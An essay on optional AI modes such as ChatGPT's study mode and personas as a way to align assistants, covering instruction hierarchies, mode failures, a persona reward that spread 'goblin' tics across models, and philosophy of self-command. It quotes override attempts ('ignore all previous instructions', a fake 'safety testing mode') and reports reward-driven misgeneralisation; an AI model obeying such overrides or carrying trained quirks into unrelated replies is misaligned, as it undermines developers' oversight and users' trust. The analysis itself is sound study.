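# Optional user-selected modes as a way to align AI, and their limits

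## What are user-selected modes, and why might they help align AI?

A user-selected mode is a named setting that changes how an AI assistant behaves until the user switches it off. One example is study mode in OpenAI's ChatGPT, which gives students questions and hints instead of finished answers. Shortly before study mode's release in July 2025, the advocacy group Common Sense Media gave ChatGPT a homework question about the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Posing as a ninth-grader, the testers then asked for the answer as one short paragraph with a few typos, so that it would pass for the student's own work. With study mode on, according to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers*, the reply began "I'm not going to write it for you" and suggested writing it together. With study mode off, ChatGPT wrote the paragraph as requested.

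A student can switch between those two replies at any point in a conversation. On one view, this freedom is valuable because people with different values can each have the AI they want, including one that restrains them. The worry is that a student who turns off help with an essay at seven in the evening can turn it back on at eleven, with the essay due in the morning.

### Restraint modes, safe modes and personas

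A mode saves the user from working out the right request and repeating it, because the provider has written the request in advance and the assistant keeps applying it. A student can type "don't tell me the answer" into any assistant, but Axios notes that users of standard ChatGPT can find it hard to stop the chatbot from giving an answer away. Custom instructions, a box in which users describe how they want ChatGPT to behave, are a borderline case. They last from one conversation to the next, as a mode does, but the user has to know what to write.

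Study mode is a restraint mode, one in which the assistant deliberately does less than it could. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (29 July 2025) describes a mix of guiding questions, hints, prompts for self-reflection and quizzes. OpenAI designed the mode with college students in mind and opened it to both free and paying users. According to the current help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, it works with every ChatGPT model. A user on the web turns it on by typing "@study" and picking it from the suggestions, and turns it off by deleting the word. OpenAI warns that the mode will sometimes give a direct answer anyway.

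A week later, Google released its own version, Guided Learning, for its assistant Gemini. *Guided Learning in Gemini* (Heymans, 2025) shows the same physics problem with and without the mode. Ordinary Gemini laid out all the information at once, while Guided Learning started to break the problem into steps. Learners had told Google that they wanted to get from quick answers to deep understanding and did not always know how. That need is slightly different from self-restraint, and a mode can serve it even for someone who isn't tempted to cheat. Guided Learning has kept its name too, and according to Google's *Use learning tools in Gemini Apps*, it is one click away at the bottom of the Gemini page.

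The equivalent in Claude, Anthropic's assistant, has changed more. It began as "learning mode", an entry in a menu of styles, and Anthropic's *Configure and use styles* explains that picking a style took three clicks. Anthropic is now removing the menu and most of the ready-made styles. According to Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills*, Learning will survive as a "skill", an add-on that the user has to find in a marketplace, install, and then activate in a conversation. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, got a stricter variant, also named Learning. It stops now and then and leaves a marked gap where the user is to write five to ten lines of code, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*.

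A safe mode limits the content an assistant produces or the actions it takes, to protect the user or other people. The largest current example is ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026) lists restrictions on material about suicide and self-harm and on romantic or sexual chats. The teen version also has homework support meant to teach and not just to answer, so one product can combine a safe mode with restraint. However, it is an awkward example of user choice, because OpenAI automatically applies it to anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*).

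Personas are ready-made characters or tones. Besides the default, ChatGPT currently offers Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI illustrates them with sample replies to the same messages. In one, a user asks whether it is overthinking to worry about a text that someone read an hour ago and has not answered. With the Efficient persona, ChatGPT replies, "You are assuming intent from silence." With the Friendly one, it begins, "Probably. But that's not a moral failing". OpenAI says that a persona changes only how ChatGPT communicates, not what it can do or the safety rules it follows. The persona also doesn't affect everything ChatGPT produces. For example, a user who has chosen Friendly and asks for code gets ordinary code.

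Other companies also let users adjust their assistants' manner. El Plural's *Cómo cambiar la personalidad de tu IA* (2026), a Spanish guide from June, covers eight assistants, including Microsoft's Copilot, Grok and Meta AI. Not all eight have modes in the strict sense, since some offer permanent settings and others respond better to written instructions or a carefully worded request.

### Why one default is a problem

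Alignment means making AI systems do what people want, in keeping with those people's values and interests. This is difficult partly because developers train a model's behaviour instead of specifying it rule by rule. They train the model on a large amount of text, then on examples that human reviewers have rated, and rely on it to generalise to requests that nobody foresaw.

Even if that training worked perfectly, a developer would still have to decide which behaviour to train for. Every assistant has a default, which is how it behaves if the user changes nothing, and that default has to serve an enormous number of people. ChatGPT had more than 800 million users in November 2025 and, according to OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, 1.2 billion by October 2026. These people disagree about politics, religion, how blunt a friend should be and what a fourteen-year-old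 may read.

A single default can also fail one person who wants different things at different times. Kevin McKee, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, told Meltzer (2026), in *Google promises to stop doing students' homework for them*, that developers train models by default to be assistants that "can do the work for the user", whereas students have to do the work themselves to learn. A nurse who studies statistics in the evening might want an assistant that does the work for her on shift and one that helps her do it herself at home. A single default can't give her both unless the assistant can infer which she wants or she can tell it.

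### The argument for letting users choose

OpenAI made the case for user customisation in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release. Users had been sharing replies they thought politically biased or offensive, and the company conceded that many of the complaints were valid. In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), OpenAI said it would improve the default, seek public input on defaults and hard limits, and let users customise the rest. Under the heading "Define your AI's values, within broad bounds", it argued that AI should be a useful tool for individuals, "customizable by each user up to limits defined by society". Reuters' *Microsoft-backed OpenAI to let users customize ChatGPT* (2023) presented the plan as a response to worries about bias.

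OpenAI favoured customisation as much to limit its own power as for convenience. It said that making every decision about behaviour itself, or building one monolithic system for everybody, would break its charter's promise to avoid undue concentration of power. It accepted that customisation would mean permitting replies that other people, itself included, might strongly disagree with. But it also warned that customisation taken to an extreme could help malicious users and produce "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs", so it wanted to set bounds.

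Two years later, OpenAI's *The power of personalized AI* (2025) returned to the theme. It argued that AI models should respect differences of opinion, as democracy does, so one person's ChatGPT may answer very differently from another's by design. A scientist might want a lab assistant, and someone caring for an elderly relative might want a supportive tone. In 2023 OpenAI had said that "society" would define the limits, but now they were "broad, common-sense boundaries" in the company's own usage policies. The page stressed openness instead of public input. It pointed to the Model Spec, where OpenAI publishes how it wants its models to behave, so that a user who dislikes a reply can find out whether it was a mistake or intended.

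The comparison with democracy is also weaker than it seems. Democracies tolerate disagreement, but they settle some disagreements for everyone by vote, while personal settings let people leave them unsettled. That works well for tone of voice, but less well when one person's settings affect someone else.

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, made the fullest case for user-selected modes in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* in November 2025. Simo argued that technology companies used to serve the world by making the most universal product they could, but that this approach stops working once a product has something like a personality. OpenAI's user research had found that some people wanted direct, neutral replies and others wanted empathy and conversation. Two readers' comments under the essay show a similar split. One described ChatGPT as something like a friend and hoped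 for "adult agency" over paternalism, while the other wanted consistency from tools and pushback from humans. A single default would probably not please both.

Simo's remedy was a range of preset personas, with custom instructions for people who want finer control. The presets were a compromise, since OpenAI's research suggested that many people prefer simple, guided choices to a long list of settings. But Simo also wrote that most people need both directness and empathy, and want a single assistant that adapts to the conversation rather than separate personas. It would be warmer about health and brisker about web searches. If that is right, improving the default might serve many users better than any set of personas.

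Simo also saw the central difficulty, which is that what people say they want in the moment may differ from what they want from AI over time. Simo argued that a company should favour what they want over time, but did not explain in the essay how to tell the two apart.

All three statements come from one company, which has a commercial interest in an assistant that feels like the user's own. The argument may still be right, but that interest is a reason to set it out step by step and check what each step depends on.

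1. People differ in what they want from an AI, and they differ about values, so no single default suits everyone.
2. Each person knows their own values better than the provider does.
3. A mode lets a person act on that knowledge.
4. The provider therefore need only set outer bounds, and can leave the rest to users.

If all of this holds, modes let companies like OpenAI and Google avoid deciding whose values are right, which is one of the most awkward questions in alignment.

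People clearly differ, but it is less clear whether the available modes address the differences that matter. In 2023 OpenAI spoke of users defining their AI's values, but the 2025 presets change its style. The gap may be smaller than it sounds if, in practice, users who choose a persona are also choosing values.

The claim about self-knowledge is weaker. A person's reflective preference is what they would want after calm, informed thought, rather than what they choose in the moment. A student might turn study mode on at seven and off at eleven, presumably with the same knowledge of their own values both times, yet at most one of those choices matches what they would want on reflection. So the premise needs some account of when choosing a mode expresses a reflective preference.

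Most of the available evidence bears on the third premise, that a mode lets people act on what they know. This requires the mode to change the model's behavior in the way its label describes. People also have to turn it on. Nearly all modes for adults are opt-in, meaning off by default, so take-up, the share of people offered a mode who use it, limits how much good it can do. Those who turn it on have to stay in it when a plain answer would be quicker, and they should end up better off than they would have been without it. A mode could meet any one of these conditions and fail the next. If people tend to leave modes that are easy to switch off, it also matters which arrangements would better keep them in.

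Safe modes are the strongest challenge to the idea that a provider need only set outer bounds, because the people who most need protection may be the least likely to ask for it, and some of the harms these modes guard against fall on people who did not choose the settings.

### How modes spread, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, OpenAI followed its statement with custom instructions, which users wrote as free text. Customisation mostly took this form for the next two years, though in January 2025 the company added separate fields for the traits users wanted ChatGPT to have and the rules it should follow.

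The restraint modes then arrived almost together. Anthropic gave Claude's learning mode to education customers in April 2025 and to everyone in August, as AlternativeTo's *Claude's learning mode is now available to all users* records. OpenAI's study mode and Google's Guided Learning came out between those two releases, close to the second. The companies had a reason to hurry. The share of American teenagers who said they used ChatGPT for schoolwork had doubled from 13% in 2023 to 26% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center figures cited by Axios, and OpenAI was trying to lose its reputation as a cheating tool. Simo's presets followed in November. By December ChatGPT also had controls for its tone, which Komando (2026) was still introducing to readers ten months later in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*.

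Until 2026, the person using the assistant chose the mode. That year, others began to choose it, at least for young people. ChatGPT for Teens applies automatically. Parents with a linked account can now schedule "study hours", when a teenager's new conversations start in study mode but existing ones do not change. Some universities can require study mode in their ChatGPT workspaces, which removes the button for it.

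Google changed course in schools more abruptly. Earlier in 2026 it turned Gemini on for all students by default, which caught many school districts off guard. It reversed that decision on 3 November, when *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026) announced that Guided Learning would come to Google Search and to Google Classroom, the company's platform for schools. Gemini will now be off in Classroom unless a school turns it on, and when it is on it will run in Guided Learning, so a mode that students once chose for themselves is now how the assistant works on school accounts. *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google as saying that Search will also stay off for student accounts until administrators "explicitly turn" it on.

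Schools' options are limited too. A district that wants no AI on its devices has to give up Google Search, because Google says it cannot simply switch off the AI inside it. Eisha Buch of Common Sense Media told Meltzer that this was a "choice that isn't really a choice", since hardly any school will do without Search. Buch wants Google to let schools turn off the AI summaries and keep the search engine, an option Google does not offer.

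## How does a mode change what the model does?

When a user selects a mode, the company's software usually adds hidden instructions to the conversation and leaves the model itself unchanged. The model behaves differently because its developer trained it to follow such instructions.

### What happens after the click

A model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with its source. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) distinguishes "system" messages, which come from OpenAI, from messages by an application's developer, the user, the assistant, and tools such as a web browser. Users typically see only their own messages and the assistant's replies, and may not know that the system and developer messages exist.

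Suppose a student using ChatGPT's study mode asks for the dimensions of a garden that is 3 metres longer than it is wide and has an area of 40 square metres. ChatGPT's software sends the model this question together with the study instructions, and the model bases its reply on both. Given only the question, the model would probably set up an equation, solve it and report 5 metres by 8, but the instructions make it more likely to ask the student how to turn the description into an equation. The instructions stay in the conversation until the student switches the mode off.

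Personas work the same way. ChatGPT used to offer one named Nerdy, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) quotes part of its hidden text. The text described the model as "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human" and said it must "undercut pretension through playful use of language". This describes a character and doesn't list permitted words, so the model had to infer what such a mentor would write.

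A language model can continue any text it receives, but that ability alone doesn't make it treat a paragraph like this as an order and another passage as a question. OpenAI therefore trains its models further on conversations in the labelled format to teach them which labels carry authority.

### Which instructions win

Instructions can conflict, and OpenAI ranks them in what it calls the chain of command. The model should follow the instruction with more authority. If two have equal rank, the later one wins. The October 2025 edition set out these levels:

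| Level | Where the instruction comes from | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec only | Nobody in a conversation | The ban on sexual content involving minors |
| System | OpenAI | OpenAI, within the root rules | Rules that vary with the user's age |
| Developer | The developer of an application, or a default in the Spec | OpenAI; developers can also replace the defaults | A maths tutor that withholds solutions |
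| User | The person chatting, or a default in the Spec | OpenAI and developers; users can also replace the defaults explicitly | Objectivity |
| Guideline | A weak default in the Spec | Anyone above, even by implication | Avoiding swear words |

OpenAI has since revised the Spec. The current edition, of 29 October 2026, is built around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with an earlier one and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". However, the rule that the model should limit the side effects of its actions, such as deleting files, dropped from root to user level. A user can now override it explicitly, although Mowshowitz reports that this may make no practical difference. Most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI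 rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

Users have the most freedom over style. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a hint from the user is enough to change the tone. For example, someone who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed swearing. Changing truthfulness or objectivity takes an explicit instruction, because OpenAI does not want them to "quietly drift based on vibes". In 2025, OpenAI also committed that customisation in its own products should never override anything above the guideline level. Under these rules, a ChatGPT persona can make the assistant curt or whimsical but not less objective. The rules don't establish whether a change of tone affects accuracy in practice.

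A mode can't permit what the root rules forbid. In one worked example from the October 2025 edition, a system message announces a "safety testing mode" in which the model should ignore all safety policies. When a user then makes a request that a root rule prohibits, the correct reply is a refusal.

If a student types "don't tell me the answer" and later types "just tell me," both are user-level instructions, and the model follows the later one. When a restraint mode relies on a hidden instruction from OpenAI or a developer, that instruction ranks higher, so a request in the chat should not override it. In OpenAI's example, the garden problem, a developer has told the model to tutor a ninth-grader without giving the solution. If the student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem, the model should offer to work through it together and ask for the first step.

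A user who selects a mode can therefore give their earlier wish more authority than their later one, at least until they switch the mode off. But in the tutoring example someone else imposed the rule, whereas in study mode the student asked for it. OpenAI wants the model to follow the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and a student's intent is debatable when they plead for the answer. They could be giving in to the temptation they wanted help with, or they could have sincerely changed their mind.

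The 2026 edition also helps explain why the model needs a mode to hold back help. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but must not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. By the same reasoning, ordinary ChatGPT shouldn't withhold an essay because the student might rather learn to write one. The student has to ask for that, for example by selecting study mode.

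Anthropic relies more on judgment. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer good values and judgment to strict rules. Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, users, and "operators", the businesses and developers that build on Anthropic's platform. It should respect an operator's reasonable product decisions without asking for a justification, so a school's application could presumably limit Claude to giving hints. Users have the right to make decisions about their own lives, and if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should attempt the fix anyway.

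Claude should also give weight to a user's long-term flourishing, without being paternalistic. That could help a student who has forgotten to turn on a learning mode. But it also makes Claude's behaviour less predictable, a drawback of using judgment that Askell and colleagues accept. Predictability matters particularly for modes, because a person who picks a label from a menu relies on it to mean roughly the same thing every time.

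### Instructions compared with training

OpenAI chose to build study mode with "custom system instructions". In its July 2025 announcement, the company said this approach let it learn quickly from students' feedback and improve the mode. It accepted that the approach would also lead to "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations". OpenAI planned to train the behaviour directly into its main models once it knew what worked best.

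An instruction is text that a company can rewrite quickly, and it affects only the conversations that contain it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, and every conversation with the model uses the same weights. A developer can train a behaviour to appear only after a particular cue, such as the study instructions, but then the model has to learn when not to produce the behaviour as well as how to produce it.

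It is unclear whether OpenAI has carried out its plan for study mode. The mode is available on every ChatGPT model, which would be consistent with either method, and the company's current help page does not describe how the mode is implemented.

Training would probably make the mode more reliable, but not perfect. In March 2026 OpenAI listed several reasons why its models fall short of the Model Spec. Training can lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach something that contradicts it, and it can't cover every situation real users create. A model can also give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations. When OpenAI published the new edition in October, it again conceded that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin reports. It was then testing new training methods.

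### When a mode does not hold

OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that study mode may give a direct answer, and suggests that the student then ask for hints, for one question at a time, or for a quiz before the explanation. The student therefore has to phrase the request, which the mode was supposed to make unnecessary. The advice also comes too late for the current problem, because the student has already seen the answer.

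Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT’s Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) describes a subtler version of the problem. A writing teacher gave ChatGPT a college assignment on whether social media is good or bad for society. ChatGPT said it would help but would not write the paper. When the teacher chose the negative side, it offered a list of common complaints about social media without asking for the teacher's own reasons. It then supplied a thesis statement with three blanks. When the teacher submitted a rough opening paragraph that included "I hate it", ChatGPT gave fair criticism and then supplied a polished rewrite as an "example".

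According to the teacher, the model included the rewrite in its feedback on the paragraph without being tricked into it. The mode failed even though the user was cooperating with it.

Study mode did better at mathematics. The teacher deliberately wrote 0.000084 as 8.4 × 10⁻⁷, and ChatGPT caught the mistake and explained step by step how to reach the correct exponent, −5. These are one person's trials on a few topics, so they can't show how often the mode fails. The difference is plausible, though, because a maths exercise has a definite answer that the model can hold back, while an essay has none. A sample sentence for an essay is both a hint and a finished piece of the work, so it's unclear whether an instruction to guide the student without doing the work allows it.

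Long conversations may also weaken a mode. The hidden instructions stay the same length while the conversation grows, so they make up a shrinking share of the text the model works from. Some ChatGPT conversations also grow too long for the model to process in full. OpenAI explained in 2025 that ChatGPT then shortens the history, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and that the user may not know which parts remain available to the model. But the software could preserve a persona's instructions whatever else it drops, and a well-trained model could keep following them. How much today's personas weaken over a long chat is an open question.

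### How the Nerdy persona spread

In principle, if a model doesn't consistently follow a mode, only the person who chose that mode is affected. The Nerdy persona had the opposite problem, because one of its habits also appeared in responses to people who had never selected it.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had run into a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to check for those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared in metaphors, and OpenAI was not especially alarmed.

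The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, a few months later, and this time OpenAI found that the words were concentrated in Nerdy responses. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The instruction to be playful explained some of this, but the published part of the Nerdy prompt doesn't mention goblins or any other creature.

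The rest of the explanation lay in training, where OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to make its models better at adopting personas. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers to a task, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

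OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To see whether the habit appeared without the prompt too, it tracked the two words during training in samples with and without it. Mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both. For example, if mentions doubled with the prompt, they also roughly doubled without it, though presumably from a much lower starting point.

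Later training could then reinforce the habit. Once the reward had made creature words more common, they appeared more often in the text the model generated during training. OpenAI reused some of this text for supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. A model trained on those samples would use the words even more. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

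After OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, creature words such as "goblin" became less common in GPT-5.4's replies. OpenAI also removed the reward that had favoured these words and filtered training data that contained them. GPT-5.5 had already started training before anyone found the cause. Nerdy was never available in GPT-5.5, yet the model used the words more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added a hidden instruction in Codex to suppress them and published a command for users who wanted them back.

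The evidence that the habit spread from Nerdy is good but not conclusive. OpenAI measured the bias in the reward directly, and the habit could plausibly have reached later models through reused generated text. But two rates can rise together because something else in training raises both. Training the same model twice, once with the Nerdy reward and once without it, would be a firmer test, but OpenAI's account does not include this. The company writes only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

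### Can one person's choice leave other people's AI alone?

The case for letting users choose assumes that one person's setting doesn't affect anyone else. This is close to true if modes consist only of instructions, because the hidden text for one conversation doesn't enter another. Even selecting the Nerdy persona didn't retrain the model. The loop that OpenAI describes ran through text that models had generated during training, and OpenAI doesn't trace it to users' chats.

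OpenAI's decision to offer the Nerdy persona and train for it changed the model for everyone. Even people who had never opened the persona menu were using a model whose training had rewarded Nerdy's habits. So each persona that a company trains for can alter the default, including for people who dislike that persona, and they can't choose whether the company offers it.

Anthropic described the general risk three months before OpenAI published its findings. Askell and colleagues wrote that training Claude in even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how it understands itself. Their example is a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. If Claude learned to follow the rule even when doing so didn't help the person, it might come to care more about protecting itself from blame than about meeting people's needs. They present this as Anthropic's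 current understanding and report no experiment to support it, but OpenAI's findings about the goblins are consistent with it.

Using instructions to create study mode confines it to the people who want it but leaves its behaviour inconsistent. Training the behaviour in should make it more consistent, but the model could then sometimes withhold answers in ordinary conversations too. A nurse who needs a plain answer on shift might get a guiding question instead. OpenAI would probably hear about that sooner than it heard about goblins, because people notice when an assistant won't answer them.

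It is harder to judge whether values would spread as easily as a word. "Goblin" probably spread easily because little else in training would have penalised it. OpenAI trains and tests for truthfulness and against flattery, which might limit a persona's influence on those traits. But OpenAI didn't find the cause of the "goblin" habit until the next model was already in training, even though anyone can search for the word and count the results. A slight increase in deference to the user would be much harder to spot. A developer could test whether values spread by, for example, training a persona to be more deferential and then measuring deference in conversations where nobody had selected it.

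## When does choosing a mode reflect what a person wants on reflection?

A student starts a statistics course in September and turns on ChatGPT's study mode because she wants to be able to analyse data on her own by the summer. At 2 a.m. one night in November, with a report due at nine and her calculations half finished, she turns study mode off and asks for the complete analysis. A company that wants to respect her values has to decide which of these two opposite choices to follow.

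The problem is much older than AI. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to tie him to the mast and, if he begs them to set him free, to tie him tighter. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) recalls often asking graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The crew can tell fairly easily, because the bones of earlier listeners lie in heaps on the Sirens' beach. A student who takes a finished answer from an AI will probably hand it in without seeing any comparable warning.

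*Using generative AI to learn is like Odysseus untying himself* applies the story to students. It argues that generative AI tempts them with knowledge they haven't worked for, just as Homer's Sirens tempt Odysseus with wisdom. One reader objected that Odysseus had a destination before he met any temptation, whereas many people never tied themselves to a mast. If so, a mode can't return those users to an earlier aim, because they didn't have one.

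### Desires about desires

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a way to tell which of a person's conflicting desires is truly their own. People want to have some desires and not others. According to course notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, such as finish a report, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a first-order desire. A person has a second-order volition when they want a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves them to act. Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a doctor who wants to feel the craving that addicted patients feel, in order to understand it, but doesn't want to take the drug.

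Many students would like to find statistics fascinating without wanting to spend their evenings on it. They resemble the doctor, and they might turn on study mode because they like the idea of being studious. The student in the example has a second-order volition if she wants to act on her desire to learn whenever it conflicts with her desire to be finished.

Frankfurt then compares three addicts. The unwilling addict takes the drug but wants not to act on his craving, so he can say that he acts against his will. The wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his craving. The student could resemble any of them at 2 a.m. If she asks for the analysis while wishing that she wouldn't, her September choice better reflects what she wants, on Frankfurt's account. If she has thought about the switch and stands behind it, the later choice is as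 much her own as the earlier one. If she has never cared which desire she acts on, she has no second-order volition, so study mode doesn't express one even if it is on.

In his later lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) argued that having a desire does not by itself give a person a reason to act. Instead, it gives the person "a problem", namely whether to identify with the desire or treat it as an outlaw. A person who identifies with a desire gives it some place among their priorities, perhaps a low one, whereas an outlawed desire gets no place, however strong it is. Frankfurt's example is a father who suddenly feels an impulse to kill his beloved son and recoils from it.

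The student's wish to be finished is very different from that impulse. She probably accepts that sleep and a pass mark matter, but ranks them below learning on most nights. Frankfurt's theory therefore gives less support to restraint than the comparison with addiction suggests. On his theory, a craving can be alien to the person who has it, but the student's late-night reasons are mostly her own, and she has to weigh them.

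A second-order desire is still a desire, so it is unclear why it should have more authority than the one it judges. The student might have a third-order wish to stop being someone who sets herself rules about studying, and a fourth-order view about that wish. Holton, in *Free Will XII*, presents this regress and the philosopher Gary Watson's alternative, which appeals to what a person values instead of to a higher level of desire. Frankfurt later stressed wholehearted identification. Scanlon, in *Reasons and Passions*, sees this as a shift from asking when a desire is a person's own, as a condition of judging that person morally, towards an ideal of psychic health. Wholeheartedness stops the regress, but it helps least with people who are torn, the ones who might want a restraint mode.

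In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, the philosopher Joshua Knobe (2024) doubts that the levels of desire explain people's judgements at all. He starts with Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people feel that the craving is not part of her true self. Knobe then reverses the case and argues that the second-order desire does not produce this judgement. An observer who says that the "real" student is the one who turned study mode on should therefore check whether they are reporting the student's priorities or their own approval of studying.

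### Two selves and one switch

In *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (1980), the economist Thomas Schelling treats such conflicts as contests between two people who share a body and take turns being in charge. He recalls seeing a film about Admiral Byrd's Antarctic expedition as a boy and resolving to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. The warm boy who made that decision at bedtime was cursed in the night by a cold boy, who resolved to put the blanket back the next day. But by the next bedtime the warm boy was in charge again. Schelling never worked out whether, if his dreams of going to the Antarctic had come true, both boys would have been glad that the warm one made the decision.

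In September the student is in the same position as the warm boy, making a decision for November without feeling November's pressure. Schelling suspected that people who resolve to run three miles before breakfast may just have forgotten how unpleasant running is, rather than being unusually far-sighted.

People sometimes want to act on a preference they expect to have later, and sometimes want to stop themselves from acting on it. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, contrasts two hotel guests who both expect to want to watch a film that night. One makes sure the room has a television, and the other asks for a room without one. The nurse who wants plain answers on shift and guiding questions in the evening is like the first guest. Her two preferences don't conflict, so a mode she can switch instantly suits her well. The student who turned on study mode to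 resist her own impatience is like the second guest, and an instant switch lets her give in to that impatience.

Schelling warned that people who judge these contests are not impartial. In discussing someone who won't get out of bed, he noticed that he wrote only when awake, so the self that would rather stay in bed "goes unrepresented". He also admitted that he liked other people to get their work done. Teachers and product designers, who mostly think about study modes during the day and have no deadline the next morning, presumably have the same biases.

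Schelling's hardest case is a patient who begs at night to die and at midday is relieved that nobody listened. He suggests that it may be a mistake to look for the authentic self here, since "Both selves can be authentic". The problem is then how to be fair to two selves with opposite needs. Far less is at stake for the student, but the same reasoning applies. Even if what the student wants in September deserves more weight, what the student wants at 2 a.m. still deserves some.

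### The planner and the nobleman

Jon Elster, who wrote *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), had more confidence in the self that plans. According to Verbeek (2007), Elster's advice applies to a Ulysses who expects to keep his reason but foresees that his preferences will change. On the orthodox theory of rational choice, it would then be rational for him to go to the Sirens, because that would satisfy his strongest preference at the time. Elster advised treating the expected change like weakness of will and guarding against it with a commitment device, an arrangement by which people deliberately limit their own later choices.

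Elster also proposed a test for the authentic self, which Schelling reports in a footnote. Typically one self plans ahead and tries to constrain the other, while the other thinks only about the present episode. Elster took this asymmetry as a reason to side with the planner. The test favours the student's September choice, because in September she made arrangements for November, while at 2 a.m. she is making none about September. But people can also plan to harm themselves. Someone with anorexia may carefully plan meals to resist a hunger that involves no planning, and few people would side with the plan. Planning is therefore some evidence that a person has reflected on a preference, but not proof.

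An example in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) raises the question of how long an earlier self keeps its authority. A young Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He expects his ideals to fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as "his corrupted later self", and in middle age he does ask her to let him revoke the document.

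Parfit thinks the wife might reasonably still feel bound to the young man she married. But this depends on seeing the loss of his ideals as something like a death. In ordinary cases, most people believe someone of sound mind can always release another person from a promise made to them. Parfit gives the example of a general who orders an attack at dawn, tells his troops to ignore any later order, and then orders a retreat. The troops should retreat. OpenAI's rule for conflicting messages from the same user also gives priority to the later one. Parfit makes an exception for clouded judgement, as in addiction, extreme stress or the extraordinary temptation Odysseus faced. A smoker who asked a friend never to give him cigarettes can't cancel the request simply by begging for one.

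The student kept her ideals between September and November. She still wants to learn statistics, so it would be strange to treat her as two people. *Parfit and the Russians*, a 1989 reply in the journal *Analysis*, argues that even the nobleman's case is more complex than Parfit thinks, and that living by Parfit's view might be far harder than he allows. Parfit's distinction between clouded and sound judgement is the part of his discussion that is useful for the student's case.

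The late hour alone doesn't show which of these she has. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2022) describes someone who pledges to get up at six, is still awake at midnight and drops the pledge because they wouldn't get enough sleep. They are tired, but they have learned something relevant and drawn a sensible conclusion from it. The student may have done the same if, for example, she has just discovered that this report decides whether she passes the course. If she knew that all along and is just sick of the calculations, her September choice is a better guide to what she wants on reflection.

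We could separate the two by asking what she would have said in September about this particular night. She might have said that she wanted hints all year except when a pass was at stake. If so, both choices match the same reflective preference, and study mode was just too crude to express it.

### Conditions for a restraint that serves the chooser

None of these writers was thinking of an AI assistant. But their arguments suggest when a company can reasonably treat an opt-in restraint as something the user wants on reflection:

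1. The user knows what the mode does.
2. They choose it calmly.
3. They still endorse it after living with it.
4. They could have chosen otherwise from a fair menu.
5. They can revise the choice, but not at the moment of temptation.

A person must first understand what a mode does, because they can't intend a setting to help one desire win over another if they have misunderstood it. A student who turns on "study mode" the night before an exam expecting tidy revision notes, and instead gets a series of questions, has not chosen to restrain themselves. Someone who believes the mode will never reveal an answer doesn't fully understand it either.

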